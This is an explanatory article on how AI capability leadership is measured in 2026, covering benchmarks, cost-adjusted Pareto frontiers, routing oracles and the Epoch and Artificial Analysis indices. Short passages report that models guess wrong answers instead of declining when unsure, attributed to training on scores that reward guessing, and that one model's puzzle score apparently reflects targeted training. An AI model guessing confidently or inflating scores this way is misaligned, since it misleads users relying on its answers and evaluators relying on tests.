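# Where the AI capability frontier lies when ability, efficiency and cost point to different leaders

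## What counts as the frontier and how two systems are compared

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the best result that any AI system has reached on a stated measure by a stated date. The measure might be the share of physics problems a system solves, or the money it spends to repair a piece of software. People often use the word more loosely to mean whichever model is "the best", which did little harm while one model led on most measures. As of late 2026, however, the highest score, the lowest price for a good score and the fastest answer often belong to different systems, and developers hold some of their strongest systems back. To check a claim that a model leads, a reader therefore needs to know the measure, the date and which models were counted. The usual convention is to count only models that the public can use. Raschka (2026) follows it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight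 Models?*, which plots the best available score day by day.

### How developers build and run a language model

The systems compared here are large language models. These are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them.

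Developers set those numbers in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that come next in the text get a higher probability. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that led to good attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

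In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) judges that, on balance, reinforcement learning now takes more computing than pretraining. For example, the developer of a model named Beam pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as many chip-weeks. Lambert also describes a middle stage of training on high-quality text and worked reasoning. Since developers choose which tasks a model practises during reinforcement learning, two models that predict text equally well can differ in their ability at coding or science.

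Providers also charge by the token, usually at a higher price for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends. The testing firm Artificial Analysis explains in its *Benchmarking Methodology* that models split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can take more tokens in one model than in another. Most leading models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that too. A control called reasoning effort sets how much reasoning they do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three levels, low, medium and max, which the programmer Willison (2026) tried out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* by asking for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at each level. A setting is one model at one level of effort. Most published rankings rank settings rather than models. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page has a separate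 entry for OpenAI's model with reasoning switched off.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs 66 tasks three times each, and automatic tests pass or fail every attempt. If 120 of the 198 attempts pass, the score is 60.6%. The firm labels this "pass@1", meaning that only the first answer in each attempt counts. Repeating each task helps average out luck.

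A model cannot run commands by itself, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and turns. For a benchmark of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses a harness called Stirrup. The model gets the task, a folder of source files and a tool that runs code on an isolated machine with no internet. It writes a command, and Stirrup runs it and returns the output. This repeats for up to 500 turns, until the model submits its files or ends the attempt. The same model may well score differently with a 50-turn limit or a web browser, so strictly speaking, the score measures the model and harness together.

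Scoring rules matter as much. On a test of routine business software, Artificial Analysis gives a model partial credit for each objective it completes, but zero for the whole task if it breaks something it should have left alone. A model that finishes half of every task without doing damage can therefore outrank one that finishes nearly everything but often does damage. Scoring the same transcripts by objectives alone could reverse the order.

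Small gaps between scores also deserve suspicion. In October 2026, the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with the 66.4 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The test has 66 tasks, so the 0.7-point gap is less than half of one task, and a second run could easily have put Claude Opus 5.5 behind.

### From one leader to several

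In early 2023, OpenAI was clearly in the lead. Its GPT-4, released that March, scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, up from GPT-3's 43.9% three years earlier. OpenAI also led on Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. Its top model had 1,322 points to Google's 1,117, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Arena's points work like chess ratings, and under the usual chess formula a gap of that size means winning about three votes in four.

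By March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, which by the same formula gives the leader about 53% of votes against the fourth. Stanford HAI concludes that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. The Arena figures alone don't fully support that conclusion, since a visitor's vote records a preference between two answers and may miss differences that appear only on hard tasks. The report also cites research suggesting that Arena standing partly reflects adaptation to the site. Still, no company in 2026 had a lead as large as OpenAI's in 2023.

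Adjustable reasoning made systems even harder to compare. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) dates this change to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which showed that a model could do better at mathematics and code by spending more tokens on a problem. After that, a model no longer had a single score or a single cost. Developers also began to sell families of models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Artificial Analysis scored them at fifteen settings.

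Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Opus and the more expensive Fable. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable without the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only authorized organizations can use it. OpenAI makes GPT-6, with Astra as the top model and Sol as a cheaper version. Google makes Gemini 4. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Amazon's Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model. Chinese developers often label a version built for top ability "Pro" and one built for economy "Flash".

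These labels are a rough guide to rank. In October, according to the scores Willison quotes, Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' combined index, while the more expensive Fable 5.1 scored 53. The labels also go out of date quickly. Astra first appeared in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis already marks that version as deprecated and directs readers to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Three things people mean by "the frontier"

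"The frontier" often means the highest score. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on December 3, 2026, with 368 on an index that Artificial Analysis builds from many tests, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337.

A buyer usually wants the best score at a given cost, so two systems with the same score may not be equally good choices. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' main index at about 40% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A different model led at the cheap end. Willison describes a chart in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 for about three cents a task, while the models that score higher cost between 40 cents and three dollars.

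People who worry about what AI might soon do tend to use "the frontier" to mean the most capable model in existence, released or not. Outsiders can rarely test that model, but developers sometimes disclose that they have unreleased ones. For example, the text-prediction figures that OpenAI published in November include an internal model, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plot separately from the released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. A public ranking therefore gives a lower bound on what the leading laboratories can do.

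A model's availability can also change after it has been tested. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points, but nobody could use it. Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, was the best model available, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported both facts together. Either model could reasonably be called the leader that week, depending on whether the speaker meant the highest score on record or the highest score among models customers could buy.

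### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Even when cost counts as well as score, two settings are easy to compare if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of settings that no other setting dominates. This set is often large, whereas the frontier on a single measure is one best result.

Take four invented models, each tested on the same tasks. The last three columns add the price of mistakes, explained below.

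| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Total if a mistake costs $1 | Total if a mistake costs $10 | Total if a mistake costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $3.00 | $3.10 | $4.00 | $13.00 |
| B | 80% | $1.00 | $1.20 | $3.00 | $21.00 |
| C | 75% | $1.50 | $1.75 | $4.00 | $26.50 |
| D | 60% | $0.10 | $0.50 | $4.10 | $40.10 |

B dominates C because it solves more tasks and costs less, so someone who cares only about score and cost has no reason to pick C. None of A, B and D dominates another. Of these three, A solves the most tasks and costs the most, D solves the fewest and costs the least, and B is in between on both. They make up the Pareto frontier, and their scores and costs alone don't determine which is best.

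To rank them, somebody has to say what a failure is worth. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose doing this in dollars. Their "price of error" is the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake, and if waiting time is free, the expected total per task is

cost per task + (price of error × share of tasks failed).

For model B at a price of error of $10, that is $1.00 + $10 × 0.20, or $3.00. D is the cheapest choice when a mistake costs less than $4.50, B between $4.50 and $20, and A above $20. Zellinger and Thomson suggest about $1 for a bad result in an online shop's search and more than $100 for an error in a hospital's medical notes. On those figures, the shop should choose D and the hospital A, based on the same test results.

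Zellinger and Thomson argue that for meaningful work, buyers should usually choose the most capable model because mistakes cost far more than tokens. Their tests on hard mathematics questions give some support. If delay cost nothing, the reasoning models they tested were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. When they priced delay at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. Their advice is also weaker where someone can check an answer cheaply and try again, since a mistake that gets caught costs little more than the second attempt.

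A system can be on the Pareto frontier without being the best buy at any cost per mistake. If C were left out and B solved only 65% of the tasks, B would be on the frontier because neither A nor D would dominate it. But B would be a better buy than D only if a mistake cost more than $18, and a better buy than A only if a mistake cost less than $8, which can't both be true. A customer with a hard limit of $1 a task might still want B.

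The result of a comparison also depends on which measures the analyst includes. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the token price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Assuming the answers are equally good, the standard mode dominates the fast one on score and cost, but if the analyst adds speed as a third measure, both are on the Pareto frontier. Each extra measure tends to put more settings on the frontier, until hardly any setting dominates another.

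When only score and cost are compared, though, the method does rule out some options in a real catalogue. Kaliaperumal applied it to the fifteen GPT-5.6 settings, and six fell off the Pareto frontier. These included every setting of the middle model, Terra, because for each one, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. Nine settings from a single company remained, and a customer would need to know what a wrong answer costs to choose among them.

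## Which systems lead on which tasks, and why they differ

A single overall score hides large differences in how models perform across kinds of work. Kaliaperumal collected public results for the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot released in July 2026, and different models led on different kinds of task.

| Test | What the model has to do | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix and extend large software projects | Claude Fable 5, 80.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 64.6% |
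| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, 52.7% | Best model from another company, 40.5% |
| Arena web development | Build web pages that voters prefer | Claude Opus 5, 1,712 points | Kimi K3, 1,682 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solve unfamiliar puzzles | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol also led on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the typed-command test described above, with 88.8%.

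Some of these leads are firmer than others. Under the Elo formula used in chess, Opus 5's 30-point lead over Kimi K3 in web development would give it only about 54% of the votes between them, and voting was still open when Kaliaperumal checked in August. Fable 5's lead on SWE-bench Pro is much larger, and the figures come from OpenAI, which had no reason to flatter a competitor. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier test of the same kind of work, Sol scored 96.2% and Fable 5 95.0%, both too close to the maximum for the test to show the difference between them.

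### What a user loses by sticking to one model

The loss from using a single model may be small. Kaliaperumal estimated it with 14 tests on which OpenAI had published scores for the same six models: the three GPT-5.6 models, the older GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Kaliaperumal rescaled each test so that its best model got 100, then averaged each model's results. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6. A router, which is software that sends each piece of work to one of several models, would average 100 if it used the best model on every test, so switching could add at most 2.4 points. A router choosing only between Sol and Fable 5 gained all 2.4.

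This fits the evidence, covered in the next section, that one general factor accounts for much of the difference between models. But an average over 14 tests can hide a large loss on one. Sol's score on SWE-bench Pro was 81% of Fable 5's. That test was probably among the 14, since Kaliaperumal credits part of the router's gain to software repair. If so, it accounts for more than half of Sol's total shortfall. Using Sol for everything would then sacrifice little on mixed work but a good deal on work that is mostly software repair.

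The figure also depends on which models and tests go into the average. OpenAI chose the tests in its table, and Claude Opus 5 came out two weeks later. Adding Opus 5 and ARC-AGI-3 would lower Sol's average to about 93, even if Opus 5 led on no other test, because Sol's rescaled score on ARC-AGI-3 would be 26.

### Choosing a model for every question

Kaliaperumal's router picks one model per test. Choosing a model for each question could gain more, because two models with the same score can fail on different questions. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more, using 21 models available at the end of 2025 and 16 tests of coding, science, medicine, factual accuracy and following instructions.

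They ran every model ten times on every question, which gives each model a success rate on each question, such as seven out of ten. They then imagined an oracle, a router that knows each model's true success rate in advance and sends every question to the model with the highest one:

oracle accuracy = average, over all questions, of the highest success rate that any model has on that question.

Suppose one model always solves the first of two questions and never the second, and another model does the reverse. Each scores 50%, and the oracle scores 100%.

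Ten runs don't reveal a true success rate, however, and taking the highest of 21 rough estimates favours whichever model got lucky. Imagine 21 models that each have exactly a 50% chance on some question. No choice among them can do better than 50%. But after ten runs each, the luckiest model will on average have got about eight right, and a naive calculation would credit the oracle with 79%. When scores follow a bell curve and the models are equally good, the overestimate is roughly

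spread of a single run × √(2 × ln(number of models) ÷ number of runs).

It grows slowly as analysts add models, and it halves when they run each model four times as often.

To correct for this, Fowler and colleagues calculated the naive oracle's accuracy using one run per model, then two, and so on up to ten. Accuracy fell as runs were added, so they fitted a curve to the decline and took the level where it would flatten out with unlimited runs as the corrected accuracy. In their simulations, the simplest curve fitted well only after about 50 runs, so they used a more flexible one, and they warn that extrapolating from ten runs is risky. As a check, they built a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. The correction was small on average, lowering the oracle's accuracy from 89.4% to 88.8%. The largest change was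 on BigCodeBench, a coding test, where accuracy fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

The best single model on each test scored 82.4% on average, so perfect routing would add about six points. Fowler and colleagues describe this as a 54% cut in errors. They calculated the cut for each test and then averaged the percentages, which gives a lot of weight to tests the best model had almost mastered. For example, going from 95.1% to 99.3% on a set of C++ exercises counts as an 86% cut, while going from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 counts as 14%. Perfect routing would lower the average error rate from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%.

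A separate test of business knowledge gives a similar figure. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared three models on 615 questions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88.4%. Taking the best of the three answers to each question raised the score to 92.8%, which recovers 38% of the lost marks, without any correction for luck. On 7% of the questions, none of the three models scored above 70%, so a router choosing among them could not have helped much.

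Routing should help most where the work is varied. In simulations by Fowler and colleagues, the oracle's advantage was smallest when nearly all questions came from one topic and largest when they were spread evenly across many.

### Why an oracle is only an upper bound

The other headline number from *The Capability Frontier*, an 82% cut in errors, depends on a much more generous procedure. All 21 models attempt every question ten times, and a judge picks a correct answer if any of the 210 attempts contains one. The average score rises to 95.2%. Fowler and colleagues assume that the judge never makes a mistake and costs nothing, but the attempts alone cost $9.34 per question, compared with 17 cents for the best single model.

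Guessing also becomes a problem with that many attempts. GPQA Diamond is a science test with four options per question. If 21 models each picked an option at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, so the perfect score that Fowler and colleagues report for the judge on this test is weak evidence of ability. Correcting for luck between runs doesn't fully solve this, because a weak model that always answers "B" is right in every run on questions where B is correct, and the oracle will choose it for those questions.

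More basically, both the oracle and the judge need information from the answer key, and a user who had the key wouldn't need a model. A real router gets only the question and has to predict which model will do well. When it predicts badly, it can do worse than the best single model. Fowler and colleagues call the gains "achievable today", which seems too strong, since they didn't test a router that lacks the answers. The claim is more plausible for work that software can check, such as code that already has tests, than for a legal memo, which usually has no such check.

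GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides coding work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, gives some idea of what a router can do in practice. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the firm's coding index at half the cost per task, whereas the oracle matched the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

### Who led in autumn 2026

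The leaders kept changing in the autumn. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for the nine tests in its newly revised index, and six models each led at least one. A day later the firm added Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which took the lead on four of them.

| Test | Task | Leader on October 27 | Leader on October 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Software changes that a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | Same |
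| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer tasks by typed command | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Same |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,812 points | Same |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | Muse Wonder (Meta), 33% | Same |
| AutomationBench-AA | Routine work in business software | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
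| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Same |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert reasoning and knowledge | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, with a penalty for wrong answers | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so a ranking of publicly available models would have left it out.

A list of winners like this has the same flaw as the naive oracle, because the top score on any test is partly luck. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a difference of fewer than three of the test's 70 tasks. When several models are about equally good, chance alone will put different models first on different tests.

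A difference is more convincing when it appears on several tests or when another tester also finds it, as with OpenAI's strength in mathematics and physics. Two OpenAI models scored 72% and 69% on CritPt in October, against 61% for Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 led the index overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports results from the research group Epoch AI, which combines tests into its own index. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering, 167 to 164.

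The software result is less settled. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported the same two models tied on coding, and Astra led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 59% to 52%. "Coding" covers work as different as repairing a large project and running commands on a server, so two testers can rank the models differently and both be right.

A model can lead on one test while trailing overall, as the GDP.pdf results show. Surge AI built the test from 100 tasks and 4,592 pages of professional documents. The model must combine details from text, tables, footnotes and exclusions, and answer in one turn without tools. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, about 13 per task, and an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol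 at 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 26.2%. Fable 5.1 led the index as a whole and also beat Astra on the long office projects of AA-Briefcase.

The all-or-nothing rule magnifies small differences between models. If success on each criterion were independent, a model that met 92% of the criteria would score about 34%, and one that met 90% would score about 25%. Astra's seven-point lead could therefore come from an advantage of perhaps two percentage points on each criterion. The all-or-nothing score is still the relevant one for someone who needs a complete and correct summary of an insurance policy, since a single missed exclusion can spoil the answer.

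By November 17, new releases had changed the order again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable 5.2 led on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and factual accuracy. Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, on building interactive 3D scenes, and on an early version of a robotics test, where it scored 79 to Fable 5.2's 75.

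A newer model isn't always better on every task, either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better coding, but on Artificial Analysis' coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of Sol's drop came from a test of answering questions about software, where it left out key facts more often than GPT-6.1 Sol did.

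### What models do when they don't know

Some of the largest differences between leading models concern what they do when they lack an answer. AA-Omniscience measures this with factual questions, 3,000 of them in the current version, and gives the model no search tool. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the "hallucination rate", which amounts to a rate of wrong guessing, as

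incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 59%, so among the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined or gave a partial answer to the rest.

In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 11% and 4% at high effort. The different effort labels probably explain little of the gap, since "high" is the top level for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

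A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question, so Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly, at 58%, but it also gave far fewer incorrect answers, at under 5%.

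In the net score, each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, which puts Carbon ahead of Opus 5.5 by 54 to 48. If wrong answers counted only half as much, Opus 5.5 would lead slightly. A lawyer who relies on the answers might prefer Carbon, while a researcher who checks every fact anyway might prefer Opus 5.5.

Willingness to guess can decide an overall ranking. Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its index on the share of these questions that a model doesn't answer incorrectly. In October, Carbon led Opus 5.5 by one point overall, and its advantage on this measure was worth about two points. Opus 5.5's greater knowledge offset less than one of those points.

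### Why the models differ

Developers seem to cause much of this variation on purpose, through the tasks they choose for reinforcement learning. Kaliaperumal explains that this training works well where a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on code. Moonshot aimed Kimi K3 at long coding and research tasks and changed the network's design to handle long texts more efficiently. Kimi K3 then set a record of 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web.

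OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for typed-command work and for working in teams. Its Ultra mode, which splits a job among several copies of the model, raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.8% to 91.9%. Both companies did well on the tasks they targeted, which fits Kaliaperumal's account. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the extra practice.

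Practice on one kind of task may also raise a test score more than it raises the underlying ability. Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly four times the previous record. Witness is an independent set of similar puzzles that its makers kept private, so developers couldn't train on them. Kaliaperumal relays press reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, which had both scored far lower than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move.

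Kaliaperumal takes this as a sign that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. That seems the most likely explanation, but the two tests may also require somewhat different skills, and a statistical tie doesn't rule out a modest real advantage. Opus 5 was still among the best models on Witness, but without the large lead it had on ARC-AGI-3.

How often a model guesses also seems to depend on training. On the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points (Artificial Analysis). The accuracy gain is too small to explain the drop, so OpenAI must have changed how readily the model answers when unsure.

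Jackson and colleagues cite research that attributes guessing to the way tests are usually scored. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, guessing can only raise the score, and training toward such scores encourages it. The habit can also return in later models. On the current version of the test, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor. Google's rate rose from 4% with Argon to 11% with Carbon, though Carbon's share of correct answers was also ten percentage points higher.

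Taking fewer turns may also make a model's work worse. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's rating was also about 45 points lower than Sol's. Artificial Analysis reports both results but doesn't show that taking fewer turns caused the lower rating, though a model that stops early has fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

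Finally, developers sometimes restrict what a model will do. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Anthropic's safeguards mean Fable may refuse cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos would do.

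## How many test scores are combined into one ranking

When different models lead on different tests, a ranking has to combine many scores into one number. A simple average is fair only if every model was run on the same tests, and models released years apart usually weren't. Testers ran the models of 2023 on exams that current models would pass almost perfectly, and few people go back to run the old models on the hard tests of 2026.

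Two widely used indices combine test scores differently. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability from whatever scores are available. Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on every model it ranks and averages the results, changing the set when it is no longer useful for comparing models.

### Estimating ability from scattered scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

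score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them can do most of them. The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

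On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should score σ(0), or 50%. A model at 150 should score σ(1), or 73%, and a model at 160 should score σ(2), or 88%. Another ten points of ability would add only seven percentage points, because the curve flattens near the top. A benchmark is therefore best at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

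Real tests can be steeper. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists scores of 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an ability of 130, and 87% for GPT-5, which has an ability of 150. Those two results alone imply a slope of about 0.22 and a difficulty between 141 and 142.

The method can compare models that have no test in common, as long as other models' results link their tests. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 120, a new test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 73% on the old test, so its ability is 130. It scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 140. Model Q has taken only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability is 140. Model R has taken only the old test and also scores 50%, so its ability is 120. Q is therefore 20 points ahead of R, a comparison that is possible only because P took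 both tests.

Nobody knows these values in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all at once, using software that searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the actual scores. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because so few results give little information about how the tests compare.

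The formula doesn't determine the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale with two reference points, as thermometer scales do, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 is meaningful only relative to other scores. It is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between the two reference models.

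A model's score can also change after release. The software fits all the data together, so new results for one model can change the estimates for others. In Lee's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164. By October 23, it had risen to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That tied it with Gemini 4 Argon, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place. New results for Fable 5.1 itself may also explain the change.

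In November Epoch also changed the method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A week later, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score therefore differs from the October scores in method as well as in model generation.

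*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out a weakness in how the new version handles perfect scores. The S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. On the invented benchmark above, replacing it with 99% would imply an ability of 186, while 99.9% would imply 209. A model's other scores pull the estimate back toward a sensible value, but leading models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

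The newest tests cause the opposite problem. When almost every model scores near zero on a test, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard the test is.

### A weighted average of chosen tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis runs its own set of tests and takes a weighted average of the scores. Tests of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, count for 30%, general abilities for 30%, coding for 20% and scientific reasoning for 20%.

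When two models have similar scores, the weights can determine which one ranks higher. In this invented example, moving ten percentage points of weight from coding to agents reverses the order.

| | Agents | Coding | General | Science | Index | Index with agents at 40% and coding at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Model Y | 50 | 70 | 35 | 75 | 54.5 | 52.5 |

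The ECI's weights depend on how people choose and divide benchmarks, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. An index with six mathematics tests and one test of office work will mostly reflect mathematics, whatever statistics the analyst uses.

Averages from different dates also can't be compared directly, because the firm replaces easy tests with harder ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in September, most likely because the tests had become harder. The firm publishes a separate Progress Index, on a different scale, for comparisons over time. Raschka's figures, such as 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, are Progress Index scores, so they can't be compared with Intelligence Index scores.

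### The revision of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored the same on the Intelligence Index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many users thought this was plainly wrong. On September 4, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1 of the index with version 4.2.

The new version added AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which asks questions about documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, because leading models were already scoring close to the maximum. The firm also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for developers to train for them. It corrected errors in one test's answer key and stopped another test from failing code that was correct but slow. Under version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 came first and Astra came second, four points ahead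 of Sol.

The result changed again on September 9, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 points each, six ahead of Sol. The firm didn't say which version of the index it used. But it discussed two tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, that weren't in the list of changes it had published five days earlier, so it may have revised the index again in between. Astra beat Sol by 19 points on the first test and nine on the second, which would help explain the wider gap. Astra's lead over Sol grew from zero to six points in about a week, with no announced change to either model.

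Some users accused the firm of adjusting the index until it showed what people expected. The timing of the changes supports them, as does the fact that Astra beat Sol on both added tests. The accusation matters even if every change was an improvement. A tester who looks for faults only when a result seems wrong will miss faults that produce results in line with popular opinion. Over time, the index would become less useful as a check on that opinion.

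There is still a good case for the revision. Leading models all score nearly the same on a saturated test, which narrows the gaps between their totals and may have contributed to the tie. The firm also says it had been building the new parts for months and held them back to keep the index stable during several major launches.

The details don't look like an attempt to favour Astra either. Fable 5.1 came first under version 4.2, and the firm kept GDPval-AA, on which Astra did worse than Sol. The ECI, which uses a different method and different tests, also put Astra ahead of Sol, by 166 to 162 according to Lee.

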